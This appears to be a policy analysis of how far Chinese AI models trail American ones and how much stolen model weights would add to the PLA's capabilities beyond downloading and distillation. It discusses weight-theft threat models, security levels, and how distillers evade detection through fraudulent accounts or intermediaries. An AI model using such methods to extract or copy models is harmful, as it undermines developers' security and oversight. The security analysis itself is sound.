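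Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several tests, shows a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on the index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A Chinese intelligence service might thus gain little from an American model if it wanted the model to search for flaws, but a good deal if it wanted the model to carry out whole operations without supervision.

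There is very little public evidence about the gap in military skills other than hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of spatial understanding. This may be weak evidence about the gap in reading satellite images. No public benchmark results show the size of the American lead in planning an operation, sorting radar contacts or advising a commander from secret PLA files. CAISI's overall score gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but a military staff would choose different subjects and weights.

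### Whether the gap is closing

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025, three months after the company released R1. It quoted an executive who put the American lead at "closer to three months", not the 18 months others had claimed. This was one person's judgment, not tied to a test, but it fits later measurements of R1 fairly well. R1 was 130 days behind at release by Raschka's method, or a little over four months. The 18-month figure was too high for the best Chinese models of that time on every measure used here.

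The main estimates since then are as follows.

| Date | Lead in months | What trails | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 3 | Chinese AI in general | An executive's judgment | House Select Committee |
| October 2025 | 3 | Best open-weight models | General index | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | 7 on average since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General index | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five subjects | CAISI |
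| May 2026 | 4 | Best open-weight models | General index | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | 6 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | CAISI |
| July 2026 | 4 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | CAISI |
| September 2026 | 7 | Open-weight models | Furniture photographs | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | 6 to 7 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | Barry |
| December 2026 | 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Raschka |

The table shows no clear trend because the measure changes from row to row. Following one measure over time works better.

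Several of these series show China catching up. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 two months later.

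In January 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening despite the excitement about Chinese open-weight models. Tang had no obvious reason to understate Chinese progress, and results from late 2025 give the warning some support. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the best DeepSeek model's score rose from 17 percent for R1 in January 2025 to 40 percent for V3.1 in August. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, also scored 40 percent, while GPT-5 scored 74 percent. CAISI called the Kimi model only a modest improvement on V3.1.

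Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail also rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The newest general scores suggest a widening gap too, at least for now. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released new models in between. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Moonshot or a rival may well close much of the gap with its next release.

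A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in practical terms. A common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. By scaling01's estimate, the time horizon in software engineering doubles about every four months, so a model four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long. If progress speeds up and the horizon doubles every two months, the same lead will mean tasks four times as long. A study of hacking tasks, which Jack Clark summarised in a newsletter reposted by 4o4 AI, used this measure and found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The best models it tested could do tasks that took human experts 3.2 hours.

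### The best current range

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models probably trail the best released American ones by three to seven months. The low end comes from Raschka's general index and the high end from Epoch AI's hacking index. CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 is within this range. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but that estimate is seven months old and several stronger Chinese models have appeared since.

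The lag is more likely to be in the lower half of the range for general office work, coding and analysis, and in the upper half for long hacking operations. It can shrink by a month or more on the day a Chinese company publishes a new model. Most military tasks have no public test, so the lag on them could be well outside the range in either direction. Counting unreleased American models would lengthen the lag by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

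## How DeepSeek changed the estimate of what theft is worth

Until January 2025, a common American view was that China trailed by a year or more in AI and that theft was its best chance of catching up. DeepSeek's R1 cut the apparent lead to a few months, and analysts have since disagreed about how this affects the value of a stolen model. Several of their conclusions seem to conflict but don't, because some are about what China would gain and others about what the United States would lose.

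### The view in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding AI companies against China in a 2024 series of essays called Situational Awareness. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, rates Chinese language models as no better than those of second-tier American companies, and describes many as copies of American open-weight releases. Its example is Yi-34B, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete if it built data centres and power stations faster than the United States and stole the methods for making better models.

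The security essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, values those methods far above the weights of the time. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it "doesn't do that much for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods make a given amount of computing power about three times as productive every year. Two years of secrets would be worth as much as having ten times as many chips, and four years as much as having a hundred times as many. American chip controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods would offset that increase.

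In the most prominent warning about theft, Aschenbrenner put little value on stealing the models that existed at the time. He expected weights to become valuable later, once a model could do AI research by itself. A thief who copied such a model could use it to build its successors, and "any lead the US had would vanish," however far behind the thief had been. By then, even a lead of months might decide a war.

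Official statements were vaguer. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, listed theft as one of several ways China was trying to speed up its technological progress, along with investment, recruitment and academic collaboration. It called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, but its passages on technology did not estimate how far their language models trailed. The 18-month figure, which the House Select Committee later mentioned as other people's view, is a better guide to what people believed.

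### What DeepSeek showed

According to Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, China went within months from seeming far behind to having a model, V3, that matched GPT-4. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from the previous autumn, at about 4 percent of the price.

DeepSeek's low training cost roughly fit the existing trend. Better methods alone halve the cost of training a model to a given standard every eight months, so two years would cut the $78 million reported for GPT-4 to an eighth, or just under $10 million. Better chips lower it further. Just Security estimated that a final run for a model like GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by then. The early gross estimates were based on the training cost that a thief avoids, and that cost shrinks quickly as a model ages.

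DeepSeek's cost figure left out staff, earlier experiments and hardware. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. These costs matter to anyone founding a rival company, but hardly to the PLA, because DeepSeek had already paid them and published the model's weights.

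CSIS was not surprised by the technical progress, only that a Chinese laboratory had made it with a team educated almost entirely in China. One early sign was that by mid-2022 DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced available. Only four other Chinese companies had as many. The change in January 2025 was partly that Americans learned China's domestic alternative was better than most outsiders had realised.

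The release also damaged one of Aschenbrenner's arguments. He had expected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to be among the secrets China could not do without. DeepSeek used it to build R1 and publicly described the method. CSIS warned that it would be "a great mistake" to attribute the achievement to theft and propaganda, since American researchers had already reproduced some of the results. If Chinese companies can find such methods themselves, stealing them saves time but isn't necessary.

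### What China would gain

The simplest conclusion is that a stolen American model is worth less to a country that has good models of its own. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, so by early 2025 a thief would have gained very little from stealing one of those American models.

This conclusion is awkward for people who want better security at AI companies. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, discusses why protecting frontier models still matters if China is catching up. One good answer is that China may not keep up. Just Security points out that American companies can use DeepSeek's efficient methods on far more chips and build models that DeepSeek cannot. China's own models would then fall behind again, and the gain from theft would grow.

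Some American policies aim to widen the lead over China. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed DeepSeek V4 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), thought the April release showed that the American lead was holding at about seven months. McGuire wrote that the lead could grow to years with tighter controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools. But a country three years behind has much more to gain from stealing a model than one seven months behind, so if McGuire's policy works, American companies will need better security than they do now.

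### What the United States would lose

A short lead can also make each secret worth more to the country that holds it. This is true only if the last few months of a lead matter more than the earlier ones, and Aschenbrenner's essays give a reason to think they do. He wanted the United States to be able to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make very powerful systems safe. It could do that with a lead of a year or two, but not with a lead of only a month or two.

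A stolen method that saved Chinese companies three months of work would end the United States' chance to pause only if its lead was already short. An 18-month lead would shrink to 15 months, which is still long enough for the pause, but a seven-month lead would shrink to four, which is too short.

The argument is weaker for stolen weights than for stolen methods. A method saves a set amount of work, but a copy of the weights closes whatever gap exists, so the thief gains fewer months from it when the gap is small. The argument also fails if every month of lead is worth the same.

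This is all consistent with the view that theft is worth less to China than it used to be. The owner of a stolen model still has the original, so the thief's gain and the owner's loss need not be equal. The expected gain helps predict how hard Chinese spies will try, while the United States should decide how much to spend on stopping them based on what it could lose. But if the gain falls far enough, China may decide that theft isn't worth the risk of exposure, which would make the loss less likely.

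American writers kept warning about model theft after DeepSeek. An August article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2025) warned that a breach at an AI company could have "immediate and catastrophic" consequences, with financial markets and critical infrastructure as possible targets. How much of that damage would be due to the theft depends partly on what Chinese hackers could do to the same targets with their own models.

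### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2025 that DeepSeek's success should change expectations about the gap between American and Chinese AI very little. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* considers the case in which AI that transforms the world arrives soon. Greenblatt reasons that American companies will not have secured their models by then and that China will probably steal them. China would therefore have had nearly the best models even if its own industry had been weak. Likewise, if Chinese companies were ahead and kept their weights secret, Greenblatt would expect the United States to steal them.

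Greenblatt goes through three stages of AI, using RAND's scale of five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states:

- When AI can speed up the labour of AI research tenfold, security will be at level 3 or below, and a state that wants the model can easily steal it.
- When AI outperforms the best human experts, security may have reached level 4, but the model probably still gets stolen.
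- When AI is far beyond human ability, security will probably hold, partly because AI systems will have helped to improve it.

If both countries have the same early models, the gap between them depends on how many chips they have, how long they take to adapt a stolen model, and how well they use it. Greenblatt considered chips the most important and concluded that export controls should cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

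An example with invented numbers shows what this does and does not imply.

| | China's lag without theft | China's lag with theft | Months gained by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DeepSeek | 18 months | 3 months | 15 |
| After DeepSeek | 6 months | 2 months | 4 |

The lag that remains after a theft is the time China needs to adapt the model. It falls slightly because, as Greenblatt grants, a stronger Chinese industry would adapt a stolen model faster. If theft is nearly certain, China ends up two or three months behind in both rows, so DeepSeek has made little difference to the final lag. But the gain from theft has fallen from 15 months to four. Greenblatt's argument is about how close China will end up, so it is compatible with the view that theft now adds less.

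The conclusion also depends on how likely theft is. If the likelihood is 90 percent, China's expected lag falls from 4.5 months to 2.4. If it is 50 percent, the lag falls from 10.5 months to four. Greenblatt's premise has some support. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes AI companies as "a long way from state-proof security", and according to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 on a scale where level 4 was the minimum for resisting the most capable states. But there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a closed frontier model.

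Some people believe the thefts have already happened. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If that were true, today's Chinese models would already benefit from the stolen work, and China's own industry would be weaker than it looks.

### Adoption and the best model

Michael Horowitz, another of the fellows who assessed DeepSeek V4 for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the gap between the best models "the wrong question", arguing that countries turn AI into military or economic power with "good-enough solutions" that they can deploy quickly and widely. By his comparison, V4 was at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and anyone could download it.

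The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security news site, went further and called an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to integrate AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official whom it interviewed, said that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, connects them to command systems and has better operational data.

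If this is right, a stolen model is worth little to an armed force that has not yet made use of the models it can download. But the argument weakens once the PLA has connected a domestic model to its data and software, because it can then swap in a better one with much less work, so the model's quality matters more. The Cipher Brief's claim also fits some tasks badly. A hacking unit can run a model on its own computers without waiting for the rest of the armed forces to reorganise, and a lead of a few months may matter a great deal to it.

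According to McGuire's assessment of the same model, DeepSeek admitted that it had too few chips to offer V4 Pro to most of its customers. This is another reason for caution, because a cheap model does not spread quickly if its developer lacks the chips to run it, and an armed force that has the weights but too few chips faces the same limit.

### The Chinese releases of mid-2026

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July strengthened the view that stealing an American model would add less than previously estimated, at least for general work. Kimi K3 did poorly at hacking, so a stolen model could add more there.

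The American reaction shows that Washington had come to care much more about the remaining lead. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft", according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform for copying Anthropic's Fable model undetected. Both were talking about distillation. Aschenbrenner had used "theft" to mean stolen weights and leaked methods, but by 2026 American officials mostly used it for the mass collection of a model's answers. Their statements are therefore poor evidence of what stolen weights are worth.

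Fedasiuk thought that distillation explained less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe. The efficiency gain that made R1 famous came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot had independently developed its method of running many agents together. Stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese developers. If so, China's own models would keep improving even if American companies prevented all copying, and a stolen model would keep losing value.

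The summer's events neither confirmed nor refuted Greenblatt's argument. China ended up close behind, as Greenblatt expected, but there is no public evidence that it got there by stealing weights. The argument also concerns much more powerful models than these.

Horowitz's case looked stronger commercially. Fedasiuk reported in August that Chinese open-weight models handled most of the world's AI workloads. That is weak evidence about the PLA, which has to fit the models into its own systems regardless of what foreign companies do.

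### Whether official judgments changed

The intelligence agencies changed their description of Chinese AI without publishing a figure for the lead or the value of a theft. ODNI (2025), the first assessment after R1, described a "boom in generative AI" in China and a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It added that the PLA probably planned to use language models to spread false information, imitate people and support attacks on networks. Its chapter on China did not name DeepSeek. It described theft as a way to "leapfrog" technical obstacles, citing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen intellectual property of every kind. That is less data than the weights of one frontier model, so these thefts are a poor guide to what stealing a model would be worth.

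The clearest official revision came from the Pentagon's yearly report on China's armed forces, published on December 23, 2025, 11 months after R1 (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Pentagon wrote that Chinese work on language and reasoning models during 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones (DefenseScoop, 2025), but the passage gives no number of months.

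ODNI (2026), published in March, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warned that other powers' progress was challenging American advantages in national security. Its section on AI emphasised how widely China was adopting the technology and did not mention model theft. Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, did not mention it either when she presented the assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the assessment than in the two previous editions.

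The assessment's emphasis on adoption is close to Horowitz's view, but its omission of theft doesn't imply a judgment that theft no longer matters. The assessment is a short public document that covers every threat from drug cartels to nuclear weapons, and information about spying on AI companies may appear only in the classified version. It also came out before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so no annual assessment yet takes account of them.

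RAND and CSET do not appear to have published an estimate of net uplift before DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether either would now judge the military value of theft differently. Other writers continued to cite RAND's 2024 work after R1. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, repeats RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. DeepSeek gave RAND no reason to withdraw that finding, which is about how hard theft is to prevent and doesn't depend on how much the stolen model is worth.

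## What theft adds to downloading and distillation

The domestic alternative to a stolen model includes everything a military can get without stealing weights, and some of that is American technology. Chinese military researchers have built on Meta's open-weight models, and Chinese companies have trained their own models on the outputs of closed American ones. Theft adds only the capabilities that a military can't get in these cheaper ways.

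### What the PLA did with Llama

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under terms that forbid using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Daily Maverick (2024) reported that the company has few ways to enforce these terms because the models are public. The best-known military use of Llama is ChatBIT, a chatbot from researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, brought it to wide attention in November 2024.

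*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that the researchers started with Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta introduced in February 2023. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 26 gigabytes, so one data-centre GPU can run it. The researchers trained it further for conversations on military subjects and for open-source intelligence, the analysis of published material such as news reports and websites.

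The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also built on Llama-13B. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a model's text shares with a reference answer. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The researchers considered ChatBIT ready to answer military questions and to support operations.

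The test shows that extra military training improved a small model, but it is weak evidence of military value. An answer can share most of its words with the reference answer and still get the important fact wrong. Beating Vicuna doesn't show how ChatBIT would have done against GPT-4, or against a Chinese model with the same extra training.

Chinese arms companies tried Llama too. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a second AI program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Together, the two programs raised the simulation's jamming score by about 25 to 31 percent. At NORINCO, which makes weapons for ground forces, researchers explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated troops in training exercises. These were all experiments, and none shows that a combat unit used the software.

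Meta replied that an outdated model was irrelevant, which is largely right as a statement about net uplift. By November 2024 the PLA could download much better models than Llama-13B, including Meta's own Llama 3.1, so the old one added almost nothing to what was freely available. But the case also shows a limit on what theft would add. Chinese military researchers already had American weights that they could modify and run in private. By Cheung's account, they lacked military training data and enough material in Chinese. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would have been a far stronger model to start from, but it would not have supplied either.

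Llama has also become less important as other models have improved, and the best downloadable models are now Chinese. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, found that the PLA very likely uses Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as well as American ones from Meta and OpenAI.

### What American companies and agencies have disclosed

Distillation can transfer abilities from closed models, which downloading cannot. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to use a stronger model's output to train a new one. The stronger model can supply worked examples for the new model to imitate, including the reasoning behind each answer. It can also filter errors out of other training data, or grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but it takes a capable model to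 judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language.

Distillation can require little data. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). They used the examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

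Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies mostly wanted help with coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

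In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. The figures for each company are as follows.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |

In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, combined the two disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. The paper cautions that these are Anthropic's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

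The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each company gained. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were average in length, it collected only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than it is thought to have used for R1. MiniMax collected nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's progress surprised Americans most.

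The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a September 2026 cybersecurity advisory. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

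The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so DeepSeek couldn't have distilled GPT-5 to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The House joint report of November 2026 found that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities, and added that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated for seven months and received classified briefings. They also drew on the September advisory and consulted American AI developers, and SCSP similarly relied on Anthropic's figures. The four documents therefore provide less independent evidence than four unrelated sources would.

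### Distilled models in Chinese military research

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA widely use distillation, and that some had used American models as teachers (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, August 1, 2026).

The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks. Reuters says the unit works on intelligence and cyber warfare, but Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

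According to the unit's paper, the small model's summaries did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. Stealing GPT-3.5 would therefore have added almost nothing for this task. But the task was narrow and GPT-3.5 was already old, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts, a use closer to censorship than to combat. The report's more directly military examples are an image-processing model for drones and a target-recognition model that researchers tested in simulated operations at sea. The report doesn't name an American model as the source for either. These examples show that the PLA uses distillation to fit models onto small computers, but not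 that it used American models to train its drones to find targets.

Cheung, whose study supplied much of the report's material, notes that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish such work. The papers therefore describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, and current projects may be more advanced. Chinese companies probably contribute more to the PLA's AI than these experiments do, because when the PLA adopts their models, it also gets any ability those models gained from American ones. For example, CNAS mentions a DeepSeek-powered system that a Chinese firm worked on with the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan.

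### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. AsiaOne reported in November that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim than the official, writing that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Cheung is concerned about distillation but concluded that its role was "not decisive".

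Some people who follow the technology closely think distillation matters much less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's answers give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers, since large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

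CNAS counters that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of effort into distillation campaigns, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they were getting nothing for it. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but the effort could be well worthwhile even if distillation accounts for only a small part of a company's progress.

Measuring distillation's contribution directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't show how much distillation contributes either. Chinese models do relatively well at software and science, which may be easy to distil, but a company short of chips would also choose to develop those skills first.

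The timing of the Chinese models' gains counts against the official view, because it is not what one would expect if distillation were the main cause. SCSP's chart of general ability shows the Chinese models about 26 points behind in September 2023, only about three behind in January 2025, and about nine behind by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the latest, so most of the catching up came before the period they document, and the gap widened during it. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and they might have fallen further behind in 2025 if they had stopped distilling.

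Cheung cites an experiment in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences prompted Chinese models about their origins. Responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These responses could come from distillation or from training on the internet, which contains a lot of text written by American chatbots. They don't show how much ability the Chinese models gained.

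Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory a day after its release. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in July, telling American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

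American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. Sequoia sees a legal difference, because Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models. That difference matters for deciding who broke the rules, but it doesn't affect how good the resulting models are or what the PLA can do with them.

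Distillation has probably made several Chinese models better and cheaper to develop, but no public evidence shows how many months it has moved them ahead. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders have difficulty measuring the gain from any one campaign.

### What a full copy would add

Descriptions of distillation differ on how much ability it transfers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a transfer "with minimal performance loss". But MyJoyOnline quotes Trevor Koverko, co-founder of an AI data company, describing it as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system". Both can be right, because a student model may match its teacher at the tasks it was trained on, as the PLA unit's did, and be much worse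 at everything else.

Kimi K3 may be an example of distillation copying some skills but not others. According to the three agencies, Moonshot used distillation to improve its models' software engineering and mathematics. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in general ability, but its hacking score was less than half their average. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios had written in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones. Stolen weights would hold every skill the original model has, including those that a distiller did not think to ask about or that the American developer's filters would have blocked.

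The table compares the three routes.

| | Downloaded open-weight model | Model distilled from a closed one | Stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Everything the model can do, but usually below the frontier | Selected skills from the frontier | Everything the frontier model can do |
| Modification | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Secrecy | Complete | The American company may see the requests, but not how the new model is used | Complete, unless someone discovers the theft |
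| Use as a teacher | Full access to a weaker teacher | Text answers from a stronger teacher, until the company cuts them off | Full access to a stronger teacher |

Theft gives the PLA a better model to modify. It adds little freedom to modify models, because the PLA can already retrain a downloaded or distilled one on its own secret data.

Theft also offers little advantage in secrecy once the PLA has a model of its own. Distillation exposes a rival while it is collecting the American model's answers. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and an American company can learn which skills a rival is missing by studying its requests. A military that fears this can ask only harmless questions, or let a commercial company do the distilling and use the finished model.

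A stolen model could be especially valuable as a teacher. Developers who distil through paid access usually collect only the text of the answers, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers better described as synthetic data. In distillation as Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues defined it in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. One common way of doing this is to train the student to reduce the following sum:

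Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for the token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose a teacher model reading a radar report gives "destroyer" a probability of 60 percent, "frigate" 35 percent and "tanker" 5 percent. Someone with paid access may see only the word "destroyer". Someone with the weights can train the student model on all three probabilities, so each example carries more information. They can also read the step-by-step reasoning that many American developers hide from customers. And the developer can't close the thief's account or subtly spoil the answers, which the three agencies recommended doing to suspected distillers.

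Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. The same would be true of a stolen model. A Chinese laboratory could use it to train small models for drones, or to grade a much larger model's attempts at tasks.

Distillation has one advantage over theft, because the American company's chips produce the answers, while a thief has to use its own. The cost is modest for a state. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost under $2 million. The best current models may cost several times more to run, and the thief could not use those chips for other work in the meantime.

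The future value of a theft depends partly on who is right about Chinese progress. If Chinese models depend heavily on distillation and American companies stop it, the domestic alternative will get worse and a stolen model will add more. In the earlier radar example, losing American help would raise the stolen model's net uplift from 10 points to 25. If Beren is right, the change would be much smaller. Lambert notes that the best open-weight models now serve as teachers themselves, so Chinese developers could also go on learning from one another's models. But they can't distil an unreleased American model, which a thief could still copy.

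## Unreleased models and how long a stolen one stays useful

Theft could add the most military power when the developer uses the stolen model internally but has not released it, because outsiders cannot download or distil such a model. Even then, the gain lasts only until a Chinese model of the same quality appears.

### The arithmetic of shelf life

The shelf life of a stolen model is the time between putting it to use and the arrival of an equally good domestic one. For a thief who copies a model as soon as it is finished:

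Shelf life = lead over domestic models − time needed to put the model to use

The stolen model's lead over models built in the thief's own country shrinks while engineers install the copy, connect it to military data and test it, because that country's developers keep working. If the engineers take as long as those developers need to catch up, the theft adds nothing.

The illustrative cases in the table assume that the PLA needs three months to put any model to use and that an internal model is six months ahead of the best released one. Three and seven months are the ends of the current range for the lead of released models.

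| Stolen model | Lead over domestic models | Time to put it to use | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, seven-month lead | 7 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Released, three-month lead | 3 months | 3 months | None |
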